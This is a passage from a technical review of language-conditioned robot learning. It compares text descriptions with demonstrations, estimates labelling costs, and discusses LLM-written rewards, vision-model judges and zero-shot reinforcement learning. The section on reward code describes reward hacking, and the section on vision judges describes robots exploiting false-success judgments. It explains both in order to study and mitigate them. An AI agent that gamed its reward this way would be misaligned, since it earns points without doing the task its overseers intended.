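The matching loss helped more than the contrastive loss on all three problems. Alignment also matters more in TG-DT than in T2DA. On the ant problem, T2DA-T still reached 82 percent of its full return with unaligned text, while TG-DT reached only 35 percent without either loss. TG-DT's longer descriptions may be one reason. T2DA's sentence for the ant is "Please walk toward the target direction of" followed by a number. TG-DT's descriptions have several sentences and several numbers, so an encoder without alignment is less likely to pick out the relevant one.

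The paper criticises T2DA for aligning text with behaviour only implicitly and for ignoring differences in quality. The point about quality is correct, but T2DA's contrastive loss aligns text with behaviour as explicitly as TG-DT's does.

### A sentence against a demonstration

T2DA's main results don't show that descriptions are better than demonstrations, because none of the methods it was compared with received a demonstration. Zhang and colleagues adjusted every method to what they call an aligned zero-shot setting, in which no data from the new task is available before the test. UNICORN and CSRO had to infer the task from runs by their own policy. The setting fairly tests what an agent can do when a person can supply only a sentence, but it withholds the information these methods were designed to use.

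Zhao and colleagues later repeated the experiment and also gave the agents a few recorded runs of each new task:

| Agent | Information about the new task | Ant's direction | Cheetah's speed | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T2DA-T | Description | 955 | −91 | 1,104 |
| *Meta-DT* | Recorded runs | 534 | −87 | 1,083 |
| Prompt-DT | Recorded runs | 509 | −101 | 973 |
| UNICORN | Recorded runs | 459 | −90 | 827 |
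| BAKU | Both | 818 | −98 | 1,129 |
| BC-Z | Both | 697 | −109 | 1,132 |
| T2DA-T | Both | 1,012 | −79 | 1,190 |

On the ant problem, a sentence describing the task works clearly better than recordings. On the cheetah's speed, Meta-DT and UNICORN match T2DA-T, and on the robot arm Meta-DT comes within 2 percent of it. The large gap on the ant problem needs an explanation, since even a short stretch of a good run shows which way the ant is walking. If the recordings came from policies of mixed skill, like the training data, some may have shown an ant that hardly moved. Prompt-DT tends to copy the faults in its prompt, so good demonstrations might have narrowed the gap.

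These numbers also differ from the original ones. T2DA-T scored −70 on the cheetah and 1,275 on the robot arm in Zhang and colleagues' tests, compared with −91 and 1,104 in the repetition. Zhao and colleagues report that CoTA-DT, with a description only, beats T2DA-T on all four problems, scoring −77 on the cheetah and 1,293 on the robot arm. Compared with T2DA-T's original scores, CoTA-DT is only slightly ahead on the robot arm and is behind on the cheetah. The comparison also leaves out T2DA-D, which originally scored −60 and 1,376. Each team generated its own recordings, so it isn't clear which system is better.

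TG-DT's main test compares descriptions with demonstrations more fairly. After training on data from mediocre policies, TG-DT received only a description of the new task, while most of its competitors could collect demonstrations of it by interacting with the environment. The table compares TG-DT with the best of those competitors on each problem and includes the standard deviation over five training runs. ML10 and ML45 are sets of robot-arm tasks with 10 and 45 training tasks, and DPDT is a variant of Prompt-DT.

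| Problem | TG-DT, description only | Best agent with demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, forwards or backwards | 550 ± 176 | Prompt-DT, 549 ± 185 |
| Cheetah's speed | −93 ± 10 | *Meta-DT*, −103 ± 3 |
| Ant's direction | 328 ± 5 | *Meta-DT*, 358 ± 9 |
| ML10 | 361 ± 5 | DPDT, 360 ± 6 |
| ML45 | 310 ± 13 | DPDT, 312 ± 9 |

TG-DT does best on the cheetah's speed, is beaten on the ant's direction, and nearly ties on the other three problems. No competitor does as well on all five, so there is a good case that TG-DT is the best all-round method in this test. But with mixed data, its lead on the cheetah's speed disappears (−34.4 against −34.7 for *Meta-DT*), and it falls behind three competitors on running forwards or backwards.

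The test of running forwards or backwards shows nothing about new tasks, because the problem has only two tasks and Zhang, Martinez and colleagues train and test on both. The agent has already practised both directions, so the description only has to specify which one to use, and a single bit would be enough for that.

The other results may also include extra training. TG-DT can search its training data for the descriptions most similar to the new one and fine-tune the policy on the matching runs, and the published settings list one such run as the default. With 35 training speeds spread over 3 metres per second, the nearest is typically about 0.04 metres per second from the new target. A run at that speed is almost a demonstration of the new task, so an agent that trains on it is not zero-shot in the sense used here, even though no one has to record the run specially.

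The Prompt-DT agent in Bighashdel and Luck's comparison had expert demonstrations. TeNet matched Prompt-DT on the cheetah speed problem, did better on both direction problems, and did slightly worse when a robot arm had to pick up an object and put it in a new place.

In all these tests, descriptions and demonstrations perform similarly on the cheetah speed task. This makes sense, since the agent needs only one number, the target speed, and can get it from either.

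### The number in the template

T2DA describes the navigation and ant problems with templates like the cheetah's, with a slot for the exact target. To do well on a new task, the text encoder only has to represent the number in that slot correctly relative to the numbers from training.

The test targets are close to those used in training. With 45 random training directions around a circle, the nearest one is on average about 4 degrees from a new target. An ant that walked in that direction instead would lose only about a quarter of a percent of its forward progress. A cheetah running at the nearest of 45 training speeds would typically be off by about 0.03 metres per second and lose 6 or 7 points over an episode, whereas even T2DA-D lost 60. An agent could therefore do very well in these tests by finding the most similar training sentence and repeating what it learned for that task.

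This also helps explain why T2DA performed almost equally well with text encoders from three quite different language models, CLIP, BERT and T5. Zhang and colleagues conclude that their method doesn't depend on a particular encoder. But if the encoder mostly has to extract a number from the text, broader knowledge of language gives it little advantage. An agent that received the number directly, like the oracle that Finn, Abbeel and Levine trained, would have shown how much the text encoder adds or loses, but T2DA's experiments don't include one.

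There is some evidence that text encoders lose precision. In Zhao and colleagues' navigation problem, the description gives the exact coordinates of the goal, so recordings can't add information about its location. Yet five recorded runs improved CoTA-DT's return from −7.9 to −6.9. Fine-tuning on those runs made no further difference, so the improvement came from a better task representation. The same team found that, with mixed data, a task's average trajectory vector was closest to the vector of its own description for 82 percent of the navigation tasks and 78 percent of the robot-arm tasks.

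They also tested different wordings on the navigation problem, which suits this test because its episodes last 20 steps. CoTA-DT relies on the description for its first 20 steps and then updates its representation from its own run, so in navigation the description determines the representation throughout.

| Description | Return |
|---|---|
| The usual template, with coordinates, distance and compass direction | −7.9 |
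| Coordinates only | −8.8 |
| The usual template with a remark that the weather is nice | −11.5 |
| No alignment between text and behaviour | −12.3 |

The remark about the weather cancelled about four fifths of the benefit of alignment, which contradicts Zhao and colleagues' description of this performance as "remarkably stable". A person giving instructions may well mention something irrelevant, and these agents haven't been trained to ignore it. One remedy would be to train on several wordings of each task. TeNet's training data includes paraphrases, such as "move forward" and "go straight".

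Zhang, Martinez and colleagues acknowledge that their templates make TG-DT less suited to ordinary language. Their introduction gives the aim as following broad instructions without exact coordinates, such as "open the drawer halfway". But their sample descriptions for the cheetah and the ant contain a speed of "around 2.3 m/s" and a direction of "around 135 degrees". The samples for ML10 and ML45 leave out the numbers, and it is unclear what these descriptions contribute. In the ML10 sample, the robot must move its gripper to "a designated 3D location", which isn't specified, and in the ML45 sample it must open a drawer to "a specific position".

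No encoder can recover a location from a sentence that doesn't contain it. TG-DT's near tie on ML10 must therefore depend on something else, perhaps the rewards during the run or behaviour learned from similar training tasks. On ML45, adding demonstrations raised TG-DT's return from 310 to 499, the largest relative gain on any of the five problems. Fine-tuning may explain part of this gain, but we would also expect a gain if the demonstrations showed the missing location.

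T2DA's robot-arm tasks are a better test of language because their short descriptions contain no numbers. One test task is "rotate faucet counter-clockwise". The training tasks include "rotate faucet clockwise" and "unlock door by rotating counter-clockwise", so the agent would have to combine a familiar object with a familiar direction. But we can't tell from the average return whether it did. Each step earns between 0 and 10 points, with partial credit for actions such as reaching and grasping, so an arm that turns the faucet the wrong way could still collect some reward. T2DA-D's 1,376 points are 69 percent of the maximum, which could come from complete success on some tasks or partial success on all of them.

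Descriptions also help less consistently on these tasks. Zhang and colleagues found that CSRO scored 1,005 without text, nearly as much as BC-Z's 1,054 with it. In Zhao and colleagues' repetition, Meta-DT scored 994 with neither text nor recordings and beat both BC-Z and BAKU. However, CoTA-DT's return fell from 1,293 to 868 when the team removed the alignment between text and behaviour, so a system built around descriptions does seem to use them.

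Even a good text encoder can't make a policy use the instruction if the policy can find the goal in some other way. Yang and colleagues trained a robot arm to reach a target that was both visible and named in the instruction. It succeeded 54.7 percent of the time with the instruction and 55.0 percent without it. When they hid the target, so that only the instruction identified it, success fell to 12.7 percent.

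## How much training data a description still needs

A sentence can replace the demonstration when an agent takes on a new task, but the agent first has to learn from demonstrations what such sentences mean. Yang and colleagues measured how the success of their system, Text-to-3D Policy (T3DP), depends on the number of demonstrated tasks.

### New positions, distances and angles

Their tasks come in families, such as pushing an object or opening a door. The tasks in a family differ only in a position, a distance or an angle. In the standard experiment, each family has 20 training tasks, with one successful demonstration each, and 20 other test tasks.

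The robot receives the state of its own arm and a point cloud of 512 points that a depth camera measures on the surfaces in view. Neither shows the target, so the policy has to get it from a sentence that begins, for example, "Open the door to" and ends with how far to open it. In the tests, a gripper has to stop within 2.5 centimetres of the named position, and a pushed object has to move the right distance to within 1 centimetre.

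Whole-sentence alignment, which T2DA uses, has trouble with this kind of precision. "Push the object 10 cm left and 5 cm forward" and "Push the object 12 cm left and 5 cm forward" differ in only one word out of ten. The text encoder averages its word vectors into one sentence vector, so if the other nine vectors stayed the same, the average would move by only a tenth of the difference between the vectors for "10" and "12". The recordings are also hard to tell apart, because two pushes that end 2 cm apart are alike for most of their length.

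### Matching words with moments in a run

T3DP keeps the whole-sentence comparison and adds a finer one. Its trajectory encoder produces a vector for every state and every action in a run, and its text encoder produces one for every word or part of a word. The program computes the cosine similarity of each possible pair. It then combines the similarities x₁ to x_K for one word with a soft maximum:

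M(x₁, …, x_K) = (1/β) log[ (1/K) Σₖ exp(βxₖ) ]

Suppose the word "12" has a similarity of 0.9 with the moment when the object stops and 0.1 with three other moments. The ordinary average is 0.3. With β = 20, the soft maximum is 0.83, so one good match counts for almost its full value.

Averaging these maxima over all the words gives a score for the sentence and the run. A second score uses the best-matching words for each moment instead. Both scores go into a contrastive loss like T2DA's. Yang and colleagues give this loss a weight of 0.25 and add it to the whole-sentence loss.

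The policy still receives only the average of the word vectors. The extra loss helps by changing the word vectors during training so that a change in one number shifts the average more. The three training stages take about three hours in total on one consumer graphics card.

The table shows success rates on new tasks for two of the three simulated benchmarks. The last two versions use the same policy design and trajectory encoder, so comparing them isolates the effect of the finer matching.

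| Version | Meta-World | RoboTwin |
|---|---|---|
| No language | 16.2% | 7.2% |
| Text vectors from an unmodified language model | 19.1% | 24.0% |
| Whole-sentence alignment | 36.1% | 30.8% |
| T3DP | 50.3% | 41.8% |

On Meta-World, unaligned text accounts for less than a tenth of the total gain, compared with three quarters in T2DA's ant experiment. The scoring probably explains much of the difference, because an ant that walks a few degrees off course still earns most of its return, while a gripper that stops 3 centimetres from its target counts as a failure.

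T3DP beat whole-sentence alignment in all 15 families. It also had the best average on the third benchmark, ManiSkill, at 54.2 percent, although other language-guided policies did better in three of ManiSkill's five families.

A real robot arm had to put a pill bottle or a stapler within 3 centimetres of a named position. It succeeded in 47.5 percent of trials with whole-sentence alignment and 65.0 percent with T3DP. Each method had 40 trials, so the difference is seven successes, which would be weak evidence without the simulated results.

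The advantage also shrinks when a single policy has to cover several task families, as a generalist agent's policy must. After joint training on all five Meta-World families, T3DP succeeded 40.7 percent of the time and whole-sentence alignment succeeded 35.5 percent of the time. Compared with training a separate policy for each family, joint training lowered T3DP's success rate by almost 10 percentage points and that of whole-sentence alignment by less than one.

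### The effect of more demonstrated tasks

Yang and colleagues then varied the number of training tasks per family and kept the test tasks the same. These are the success rates on Meta-World, in percent:

| Method | Demonstrated tasks | Reach | Push | Pick and place | Open door | Open drawer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-sentence alignment | 10 | 22.3 | 25.3 | 26.7 | 28.7 | 16.7 | 23.9 |
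| Whole-sentence alignment | 20 | 24.3 | 45.7 | 46.0 | 41.3 | 23.3 | 36.1 |
| Whole-sentence alignment | 40 | 36.1 | 63.3 | 75.0 | 100.0 | 71.7 | 69.2 |
| T3DP | 10 | 30.3 | 37.0 | 34.0 | 35.3 | 25.3 | 32.4 |
| T3DP | 20 | 38.3 | 64.7 | 58.0 | 59.7 | 30.7 | 50.3 |
| T3DP | 40 | 47.2 | 75.0 | 76.7 | 100.0 | 83.3 | 76.4 |

Going from 20 to 40 demonstrated tasks added 33 points to whole-sentence alignment, more than the 14 points gained by switching to T3DP's finer alignment at 20 tasks. By linear interpolation, whole-sentence alignment would need about 17 demonstrations per family to match T3DP's result with 10, and about 29 to match its result with 20. T3DP therefore saves about seven to nine demonstrations per family.

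The experiment can't show whether variety or quantity matters more, because each additional task also brought an additional demonstration.

Some task families need more demonstrations than others. Describing a door task takes one number, how far the door should open, but describing a reaching task takes three, the coordinates of a position in space. Doubling the number of training tasks halves the gaps between neighbouring door angles but narrows the gaps between positions by only about a fifth. This fits T3DP's results, which rose from 60 to 100 percent on doors but only from 38 to 47 percent on reaching when the number of training tasks increased from 20 to 40.

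### Costs paid once and costs per task

Scripted controllers generated the simulated demonstrations, which took almost no effort to produce. Human operators would need longer. *Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On* (Lee, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports 38 short demonstrations per person-hour by remote control, with two people working in each session. At that rate, recording 40 demonstrations for each of five families would take about 5.3 person-hours (200/38).

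The total human time for n new tasks is

F + n · c

where F is the time spent once, before the agent can do any new task, and c is the time needed to specify each new one. Let F be 5.3 hours, and suppose a sentence takes 10 seconds to write. A remote-control demonstration takes 1/38 of an hour, or 95 seconds. A video of a person doing the task takes 17 seconds, since the same team recorded 214 of those per person-hour.

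| New tasks | Sentences | Remote-control demonstrations | Videos of a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3 hours | 5.3 hours | 5.3 hours |
| 100 | 5.5 hours | 7.9 hours | 5.7 hours |
| 1,000 | 8.0 hours | 31.6 hours | 9.9 hours |

F appears in every column because agents that take a demonstration as a prompt, such as Prompt-DT and S1, also need training data. Descriptions therefore reduce only c, by 85 seconds per task compared with remote control and 7 seconds compared with a video. Over five new tasks, describing each in a sentence saves about 7 minutes of remote-control work, after 5.3 hours of initial recording.

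The example assumes that every specification works, but with 40 demonstrated tasks per family, T3DP fails on 23.6 percent of new ones. If an operator noticed each failure at once and demonstrated that task instead, the average time per new task would rise from 10 seconds to 32. With only 10 demonstrated tasks per family, F falls to 1.3 hours, but 67.6 percent of new tasks fail and the average time rises to 74 seconds. On these assumptions, recording 40 tasks per family instead of 10 saves time overall after about 340 new tasks.

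A faster way to record demonstrations would reduce F for every kind of agent. Lee, Jang and colleagues built RoboTryOn, which converts a video of a person into a video of a robot doing the same task, then infers the robot's actions from it. On four pick-and-place tasks, a policy trained on 100 converted videos per task succeeded 51.8 percent of the time, after 1.9 person-hours of filming. A policy trained on 50 remote-control demonstrations per task succeeded 47.3 percent of the time, and those demonstrations took 5.3 person-hours to record. The conversion also needs computing time, and the networks that do it were trained on robot recordings.

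### Where the text comes from

An agent that follows descriptions also needs text for its training runs, and this text adds to F. Templates add the least. Zhao and colleagues have a program write each sentence from the task's stored settings, and T3DP fills in its templates in the same way. These sentences are always correct, but only because somebody chose and stored the target before the run. A recording of someone tidying a kitchen has no stored settings, so a template can't be filled in this way.

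In many robot datasets, the text is the instruction the operator was carrying out, and its quality varies widely. *MolmoAct2* (2026) mentions one dataset with 104 different instructions for 39,350 episodes, and others with labels like "Test run". At the other extreme, *Measuring Language Transfer in Robot Policies* (2026) counts 53,096 different instructions for 57,639 successful episodes in DROID, a collection of remote-control recordings.

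People can also label runs afterwards. For *RoboAtom*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) had annotators divide recordings into single actions, such as picking up a cup, and describe each one. This cost about $100 per hour of video. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) calls such work prohibitive for its dataset of more than 100,000 hours. At RoboAtom's price, labeling that dataset would cost about $10 million.

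Labels from models are much cheaper but contain more mistakes. Wei and colleagues counted an episode as correct only if every action in it had the right description and the right start and end:

| Source of the labels | Cost per hour of video | Episodes entirely correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | $3.51 | 46% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $2.88 | 39% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | $0.05 | 25% |
| PhysExtend | $0.00003 | 69% |

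PhysExtend, the team's own program, transfers labels from a run that people have labelled to other runs of the same task, using signals such as the closing of the gripper. The price in the table excludes the human labelling, which adds about $1 per hour of video if people label one run in 100. The method also requires every run to contain the same actions in the same order.

Specialised labelling models can offer better value than a stronger general model. *FLORA* (Leng, Man and colleagues, 2026) compared its specialised models with GPT-6 Astra at its highest reasoning effort. Astra cost $88.49 per hour of video, nearly as much as Wei and colleagues' human annotators, and scored 53.7 percent for quality. FLORA's models cost an estimated $0.72 per hour of video and scored 57.1 percent.

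Accuracy depends heavily on what the label has to describe. In *Physical Words* (2026), GPT chose the name of an action from a fixed list and matched human labels in 95 percent of 500 examples. In *CAST* (2025), Glossop, Chen and colleagues asked a model to write complete instructions to fit recorded journeys by mobile robots. Eleven people judged a sample of these instructions and found only about 60 percent accurate. The model usually recognised the objects but often got the robot's path in relation to them wrong. For example, it described a robot as following a path when the robot had left it.

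T3DP depends on this sort of spatial detail. A model given a video may well output "the robot pushed a block to the left", but T3DP needs the distance to within about a centimetre. Measurements from the robot's joints or a depth camera could provide that distance, so combining model-written sentences with measured values seems more promising than using either alone.

Some errors do little harm. Glossop and colleagues improved their robots' ability to follow instructions by adding alternative instructions and actions to the data, although people judged only about 70 percent of these additions accurate. But a policy can't learn from text unrelated to the behaviour. In *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this with a simulated robot that had learned to close a microwave. When they shuffled the instructions among the groups of training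 runs and changed nothing else, success fell from 94 percent to zero.

Their method also turns failed runs into training data by relabelling them afterwards. If a robot told to put a green container in a bowl puts a roll of tape there instead, a model relabels the run "put the tape in the bowl", which makes it a successful example of another task. On a real robot, success at the original task rose from zero to 56 percent within 160 practice runs, compared with 22 percent for the same learning algorithm without relabelling. The labelling model could also answer that nothing worth describing had happened, and removing this option slowed learning.

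FLORA treats failures differently, because its captions describe what the robot was trying to do. An agent that imitated a failed run with such a caption would learn to fail when given that instruction, so the developer has to filter out the failures first. FLORA includes a model that scores runs for this purpose.

A label written afterwards can also differ from what a person would have said beforehand. *Instructions Before Actions* (2026), a paper on driving, points out differences in how specific the words are, when they come and what the speaker knows. Someone who has watched the whole drive can name the turn the car took, while a passenger giving directions may know only the destination.

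Text still costs less than demonstrations. The 200 demonstrations in the accounting example amount to about 1.2 hours of video. At Robotics Center's rate of $36 to $40 an hour, recording them would cost about $200. Writing detailed labels by hand would add roughly $120, while FLORA's labels would add less than a dollar.

At these prices, a developer can afford several descriptions of every run. *MolmoAct2* used a model to rewrite its instructions, which raised the number of different ones from 71,121 to 146,485. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Instruct Your Robot*, paid about $0.0011 for each two-sentence caption, or $1,100 for a million clips. They trained a robot policy on captions about movement, the scene, the arm's posture and the purpose of each action, and added a small model that expands the user's instruction in the same style. Average success rose from 44 to 49 percent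 without any new demonstrations. The gain is modest, but recording more demonstrations would have cost far more per clip.

### What counts as a new task

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they tested T3DP only on the 15 families it was trained on, so a "new task" in the accounting example is a new position, distance or angle within one of those families. A new family would need its own 40 demonstrations, or about another person-hour at the same rate. None of the experiments shows that practice with doors and drawers would reduce that number.

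New combinations of words can be difficult even for a large pretrained robot model. In *RoboFollow* (2026), one such model was tested on picking and stacking tasks with a real robot. It succeeded in 20 of 40 trials with instructions from its training data and in 6 of 40 with new ones. Missing training data is one possible reason for the difference. Another is that some policies largely ignore their instructions.

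T3DP's sentences also come from fixed templates, with the same wording in training and testing. The results therefore don't show whether T3DP could handle a request for the door to be "open a crack". More varied text would be easy to produce, but someone would have to assign an angle to each such phrase.

The third limit that Yang and colleagues give is the hardest to remove. Their trajectory encoder learns by predicting rewards, so it needs expert runs with a reward at every step, even though the finished policy doesn't use rewards. Many robot datasets contain only states and actions, and a reward for a real task can be hard to define. They suggest learning the trajectory vectors from states and actions alone, but have not yet tried it.

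## Turning a description into a reward, a goal or a familiar task

T2DA and T3DP learn what descriptions mean from robot recordings with matching text. Other systems rely mostly on language and vision models trained on internet data to interpret descriptions. Such a model translates the description into a reward function, a video to imitate or a task the agent has already learned, so the agent doesn't need to process the words itself.

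| The description becomes | The translation also needs | The agent then |
|---|---|---|
| Reward code | The simulator's variables | Practises until it earns a high reward |
| A standard for judging images or videos | Camera pictures of each attempt | Practises until it gets high scores |
| A video to imitate | Millions of recorded steps by the same body | Acts within seconds |
| A familiar task | A caption for each new observation | Acts with its old policy |

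### Reward functions written by language models

The translation is easy for the cheetah. A language model given the instruction "run at 2.3 metres per second" and the simulator's name for the speed can write the reward −|v − 2.3|. Writing a reward for opening a drawer is harder, because a reward for the open drawer alone would be too sparse. A useful reward also gives points for steps along the way, such as reaching and gripping the handle.

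Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Text2Reward*, gave GPT-4 a one-sentence goal, a summary of the environment as Python classes and a list of helpful mathematical functions. GPT-4 returned a reward function in Python, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trained a policy on it. On 13 of 17 robot-arm tasks, these policies learned about as quickly and as well as policies trained on expert-tuned rewards, or better. The method also taught simulated robots six movements that had no expert reward, including a backflip, with success rates of 94 to 100 percent.

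Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, added a search for better rewards:

1. GPT-4 receives the task description and the simulator's source code, and writes 16 reward functions.
2. A separate policy trains on each function that runs without errors.
3. A fitness function F, which measures success at the real task, scores the trained policies.
4. GPT-4 receives the best reward function and a summary of how each part of the reward changed during training. It then writes 16 new versions.

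In one example, a robot hand had to turn an object. GPT-4 made the reward for the correct angle steeper, replaced the raw distance between fingers and object with an exponential function of it, and added a penalty for spinning too fast. Across 29 simulated tasks, the final rewards beat those written by experts on 83 percent. Leaving out the summaries lowered the average score on one group of nine tasks by 28.6 percent.

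With five rounds and five restarts, the search produces 400 reward functions per task, and each one that runs requires training a policy. Training that many policies is feasible in a fast simulator but not on a real robot.

Somebody also has to program F. For the cheetah, F would be nearly the same formula that GPT-4 is supposed to write. For the 20 two-handed tasks in the experiment, F only checks whether the robot succeeded, which is much easier to program than a reward that guides learning. Eureka spares experts the tuning, but someone still has to define success in code. Ma and colleagues also tried replacing F with written comments from a person who watched the robot. Most of 20 volunteers preferred the resulting running style, although it was a little slower. This method requires a person to watch the results of each round.

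Later systems mostly make the search more efficient. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MLREF*, build each reward as a weighted sum of small modules,

R(s, a) = w₁m₁(s, a) + … + w_K m_K(s, a)

and keep the useful modules from one round to the next. The weights depend partly on the language model's judgment and partly on how closely each module's reward followed the agent's performance in training. If a round produces only clearly worse rewards, the program returns to the previous set of modules. On 17 tasks, this beat strong earlier methods by 25.2 percent in locomotion and 6.6 percent in manipulation. The system still trains a policy for every candidate and still needs a fitness function.

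Other work tries to avoid that training. According to the survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the CARD system revises its reward code using feedback on trajectories, without training a policy each round, and the PROF system works with recorded data. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) divides a task into short subtasks so that the language model can write a simple reward for each.

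### Code that runs but rewards the wrong thing

Some mistakes in reward code are easy to find. *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (2026) reports that first attempts often contain syntax errors or refer to variables that don't exist. Xie and colleagues reduced the share of faulty functions from 10 percent to nearly zero by running the code and returning any error messages to GPT-4. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) uses unit tests to check that the code runs and that its output has the right type and shape.

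None of these checks shows whether the reward leads to the right behaviour. Suppose a reward function gives a robot 1 point for every step its gripper is within a centimetre of a cup, and 20 points for lifting the cup, which ends the episode. With 100 steps left, the robot earns 100 points by hovering next to the cup but only about 20 by lifting it immediately. A well-trained robot will therefore hover, even though both parts of the reward look sensible. Researchers call this reward hacking. More practice makes the problem worse, because the robot gets better at earning points without doing the task.

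Eureka can catch this mistake because F would give the hovering robot a low score. Without F, somebody has to watch the robot. In one of Xie and colleagues' tests, the instruction was to make the simulated ant lie down, and the ant learned to lie on its back. After a user commented that its torso should be the other way up, GPT-4 rewrote the reward and a new policy learned the intended position. Each correction requires another round of training.

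### Vision models as judges

Reward code needs variables such as a cup's position, which are available in a simulator but not in a real kitchen. A vision-language model can instead provide the reward by judging camera images.

*Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues, 2023) computes rewards with CLIP, the image and caption model whose training method T2DA copies. At each step, the reward is the cosine similarity between CLIP's vector for the current image and its vector for a sentence such as "a humanoid robot kneeling", so no one has to program a reward or a fitness function.

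The team trained a simulated humanoid on eight poses. A human judge counted a run as a success if the humanoid held the pose for at least half the time. It always succeeded at kneeling, sitting in the lotus position, standing up, raising its arms and doing the splits. It put its hands on its hips in 64 percent of runs, and never managed to cross its arms or stand on one leg. Standing on one leg may be physically impossible for this humanoid because its feet are round. Rocamonde and colleagues suspect that CLIP can't reliably distinguish crossed arms or hands on hips from ordinary standing.

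Results also depended on how realistic the pictures looked. With the simulator's original colours and camera, the humanoid learned to kneel in 36 percent of runs. More realistic colours raised this to 91 percent, and a better camera position then raised it to 100 percent. The humanoid learned to kneel only with the largest of the four CLIP models.

Most of these tasks are poses because CLIP scores one picture at a time. A single picture of the cheetah doesn't show whether it is running at 2.3 metres per second or 1.0. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) points out that the similarity scores can also be noisy and depend on the wording of the task. Some newer systems therefore have a model compare two pictures or grade a video of the whole attempt. In *VLM-AR3L* (2026), Gemini 2.0 Flash picked the picture closer to the goal more than 70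 percent of the time on every task, where guessing would give 50 percent.

*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on 2,831 videos of robots. Each model received the instruction and the video, then graded the result from 1 (no progress) to 5 (complete success). The best general model, GPT-5 mini, was off by 0.69 points on average, and the worst was off by 1.61.

The team's own model, RoboReward 8B, had the smallest error, 0.67. Most existing robot videos show successes, so the team created failures by pairing a successful video with a different instruction or cutting it short. The relabelling by Xu, Jiang and colleagues does the reverse, turning failures into successes. Without the artificial failures, the error of a smaller RoboReward model rose from 0.85 to 1.45.

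Lee and colleagues then used the grades as rewards for a real robot arm, which practised each task for 6,000 steps, or at least 86 attempts. The table shows how often it succeeded in 20 trials afterwards.

| Source of the reward | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before practice) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
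| A person | 75% | 90% |

Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 had an average error of 0.91, only about a quarter of a point more than RoboReward 8B, but the monkey task shows how much such a small difference can matter. Lee and colleagues also found a strong correlation (0.83) in simulation between the accuracy of the grades and the success of the trained policy.

A judge that works well on one collection of videos may do worse on others. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested whether 13 models could tell if a robot had succeeded in 2,197 attempts from 14 sources. It reports balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that a model identifies correctly, so guessing scores 0.5. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.77, and RoboReward 8B scored 0.62. RoboReward also scored lower on videos from Lee and colleagues' own collection, with 0.71 against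 0.86 for Gemini 3 Flash. This doesn't directly contradict the earlier results, because a yes-or-no question is different from a grade and Lee and colleagues' published ranking highlights other Gemini models. But all five models trained specifically to judge robots did worse than the general models they were built from.

The models judged success well when it depended on where an object ended up, but poorly when it depended on contact, such as whether a peg was fully inserted. On assembly tasks, none scored above 0.60. When the evidence was unclear, they tended to report success, and longer reasoning didn't help. Cropping the video to the important area raised Gemini's score by about 2 points. Gemini 3 Flash dates from 2025, so newer models may be better judges.

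### Why false successes do so much damage

Suppose a judge recognises 77 percent of successes and 77 percent of failures, and a robot starts with a 5 percent success rate, as in the monkey task. In 100 attempts, the judge rewards about 4 of the robot's 5 successes and about 22 of its 95 failures, so roughly 85 percent of the rewards go to failed attempts.

The robot can still learn if the mistakes are random, because success earns a reward more often than failure does, but it can exploit systematic mistakes. For example, a gripper just behind a cup might look in the camera image as if it were holding the cup, and a robot that found this position would get a reward every time. Rocamonde and colleagues therefore recommend independent monitoring of agents trained in this way.

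*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) also reports that false successes can severely harm learning. Its method uses 3 to 10 demonstrations to improve the wording of the instruction given to the judge, which reduces false successes without training the judge further. This makes the reward more reliable, but it requires demonstrations, which the description was supposed to replace.

### Preparing a policy for any reward

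Whether the reward comes from code or a vision model, the agent must still learn a policy. Zero-shot reinforcement learning does this learning in advance, using recordings without rewards to train many policies at once, each identified by a vector z. Given a new reward function, a formula computes the z of a policy that should do well on it.

Forward-backward representations, which Ahmed Touati and Yann Ollivier introduced in 2021, are one way to do this. They use two networks. The backward network turns a state s into a vector B(s). The forward network produces a vector F(s, a, z), which summarises where the agent will go if it takes action a in state s and then follows policy z. Training adjusts the networks so that the product F(s, a, z) · B(s′) estimates how often the agent will visit s′, with later visits discounted by γ, relative to how common s′ is in the recordings.

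The policy for z chooses the action with the highest value of

F(s, a, z) · z

and the vector for a reward function r is

z = average of r(s)B(s) over the recorded states.

This works because the expected return is the sum, over all future states, of each state's reward multiplied by how often the agent visits it. In terms of the two networks, that sum is the average of r(s′) F(s, a, z) · B(s′) over the recordings. F doesn't depend on s′, so moving it outside the average leaves F(s, a, z) · z.

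Suppose an agent in the middle of the corridor from the section on recorded data chooses an end and stays there, with γ = 0.9. Half of the recorded states are at each end, and B is (1, 0) for the left end and (0, 1) for the right. If the agent goes left, its discounted visits to the left end add up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Dividing by that end's share of the recorded states gives F = (10/0.5, 0) = (20, 0) for going left. Similarly, F for going right is (0, 20).

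If the left end gives a reward of 1, z is (0.5, 0). Going left then has a value of 20 × 0.5 = 10, which is the correct return, and going right has a value of 0. If the reward moves to the right end, z becomes (0, 0.5) and the agent goes right without any change to either network.

In larger problems the result is only approximate, because a vector of limited length can't represent every reward function. The policies also can't be expected to work well in situations that the recordings don't cover. And somebody has to provide a reward for a large sample of recorded states.

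Reward code could meet that last requirement. A program can compute −|v − 2.3| for millions of recorded states without moving the cheetah, and the formula would turn the results into a policy. In principle, a sentence could therefore lead to a policy without any practice, although a flawed reward function would lead to a flawed policy.

### Imitating an imagined video

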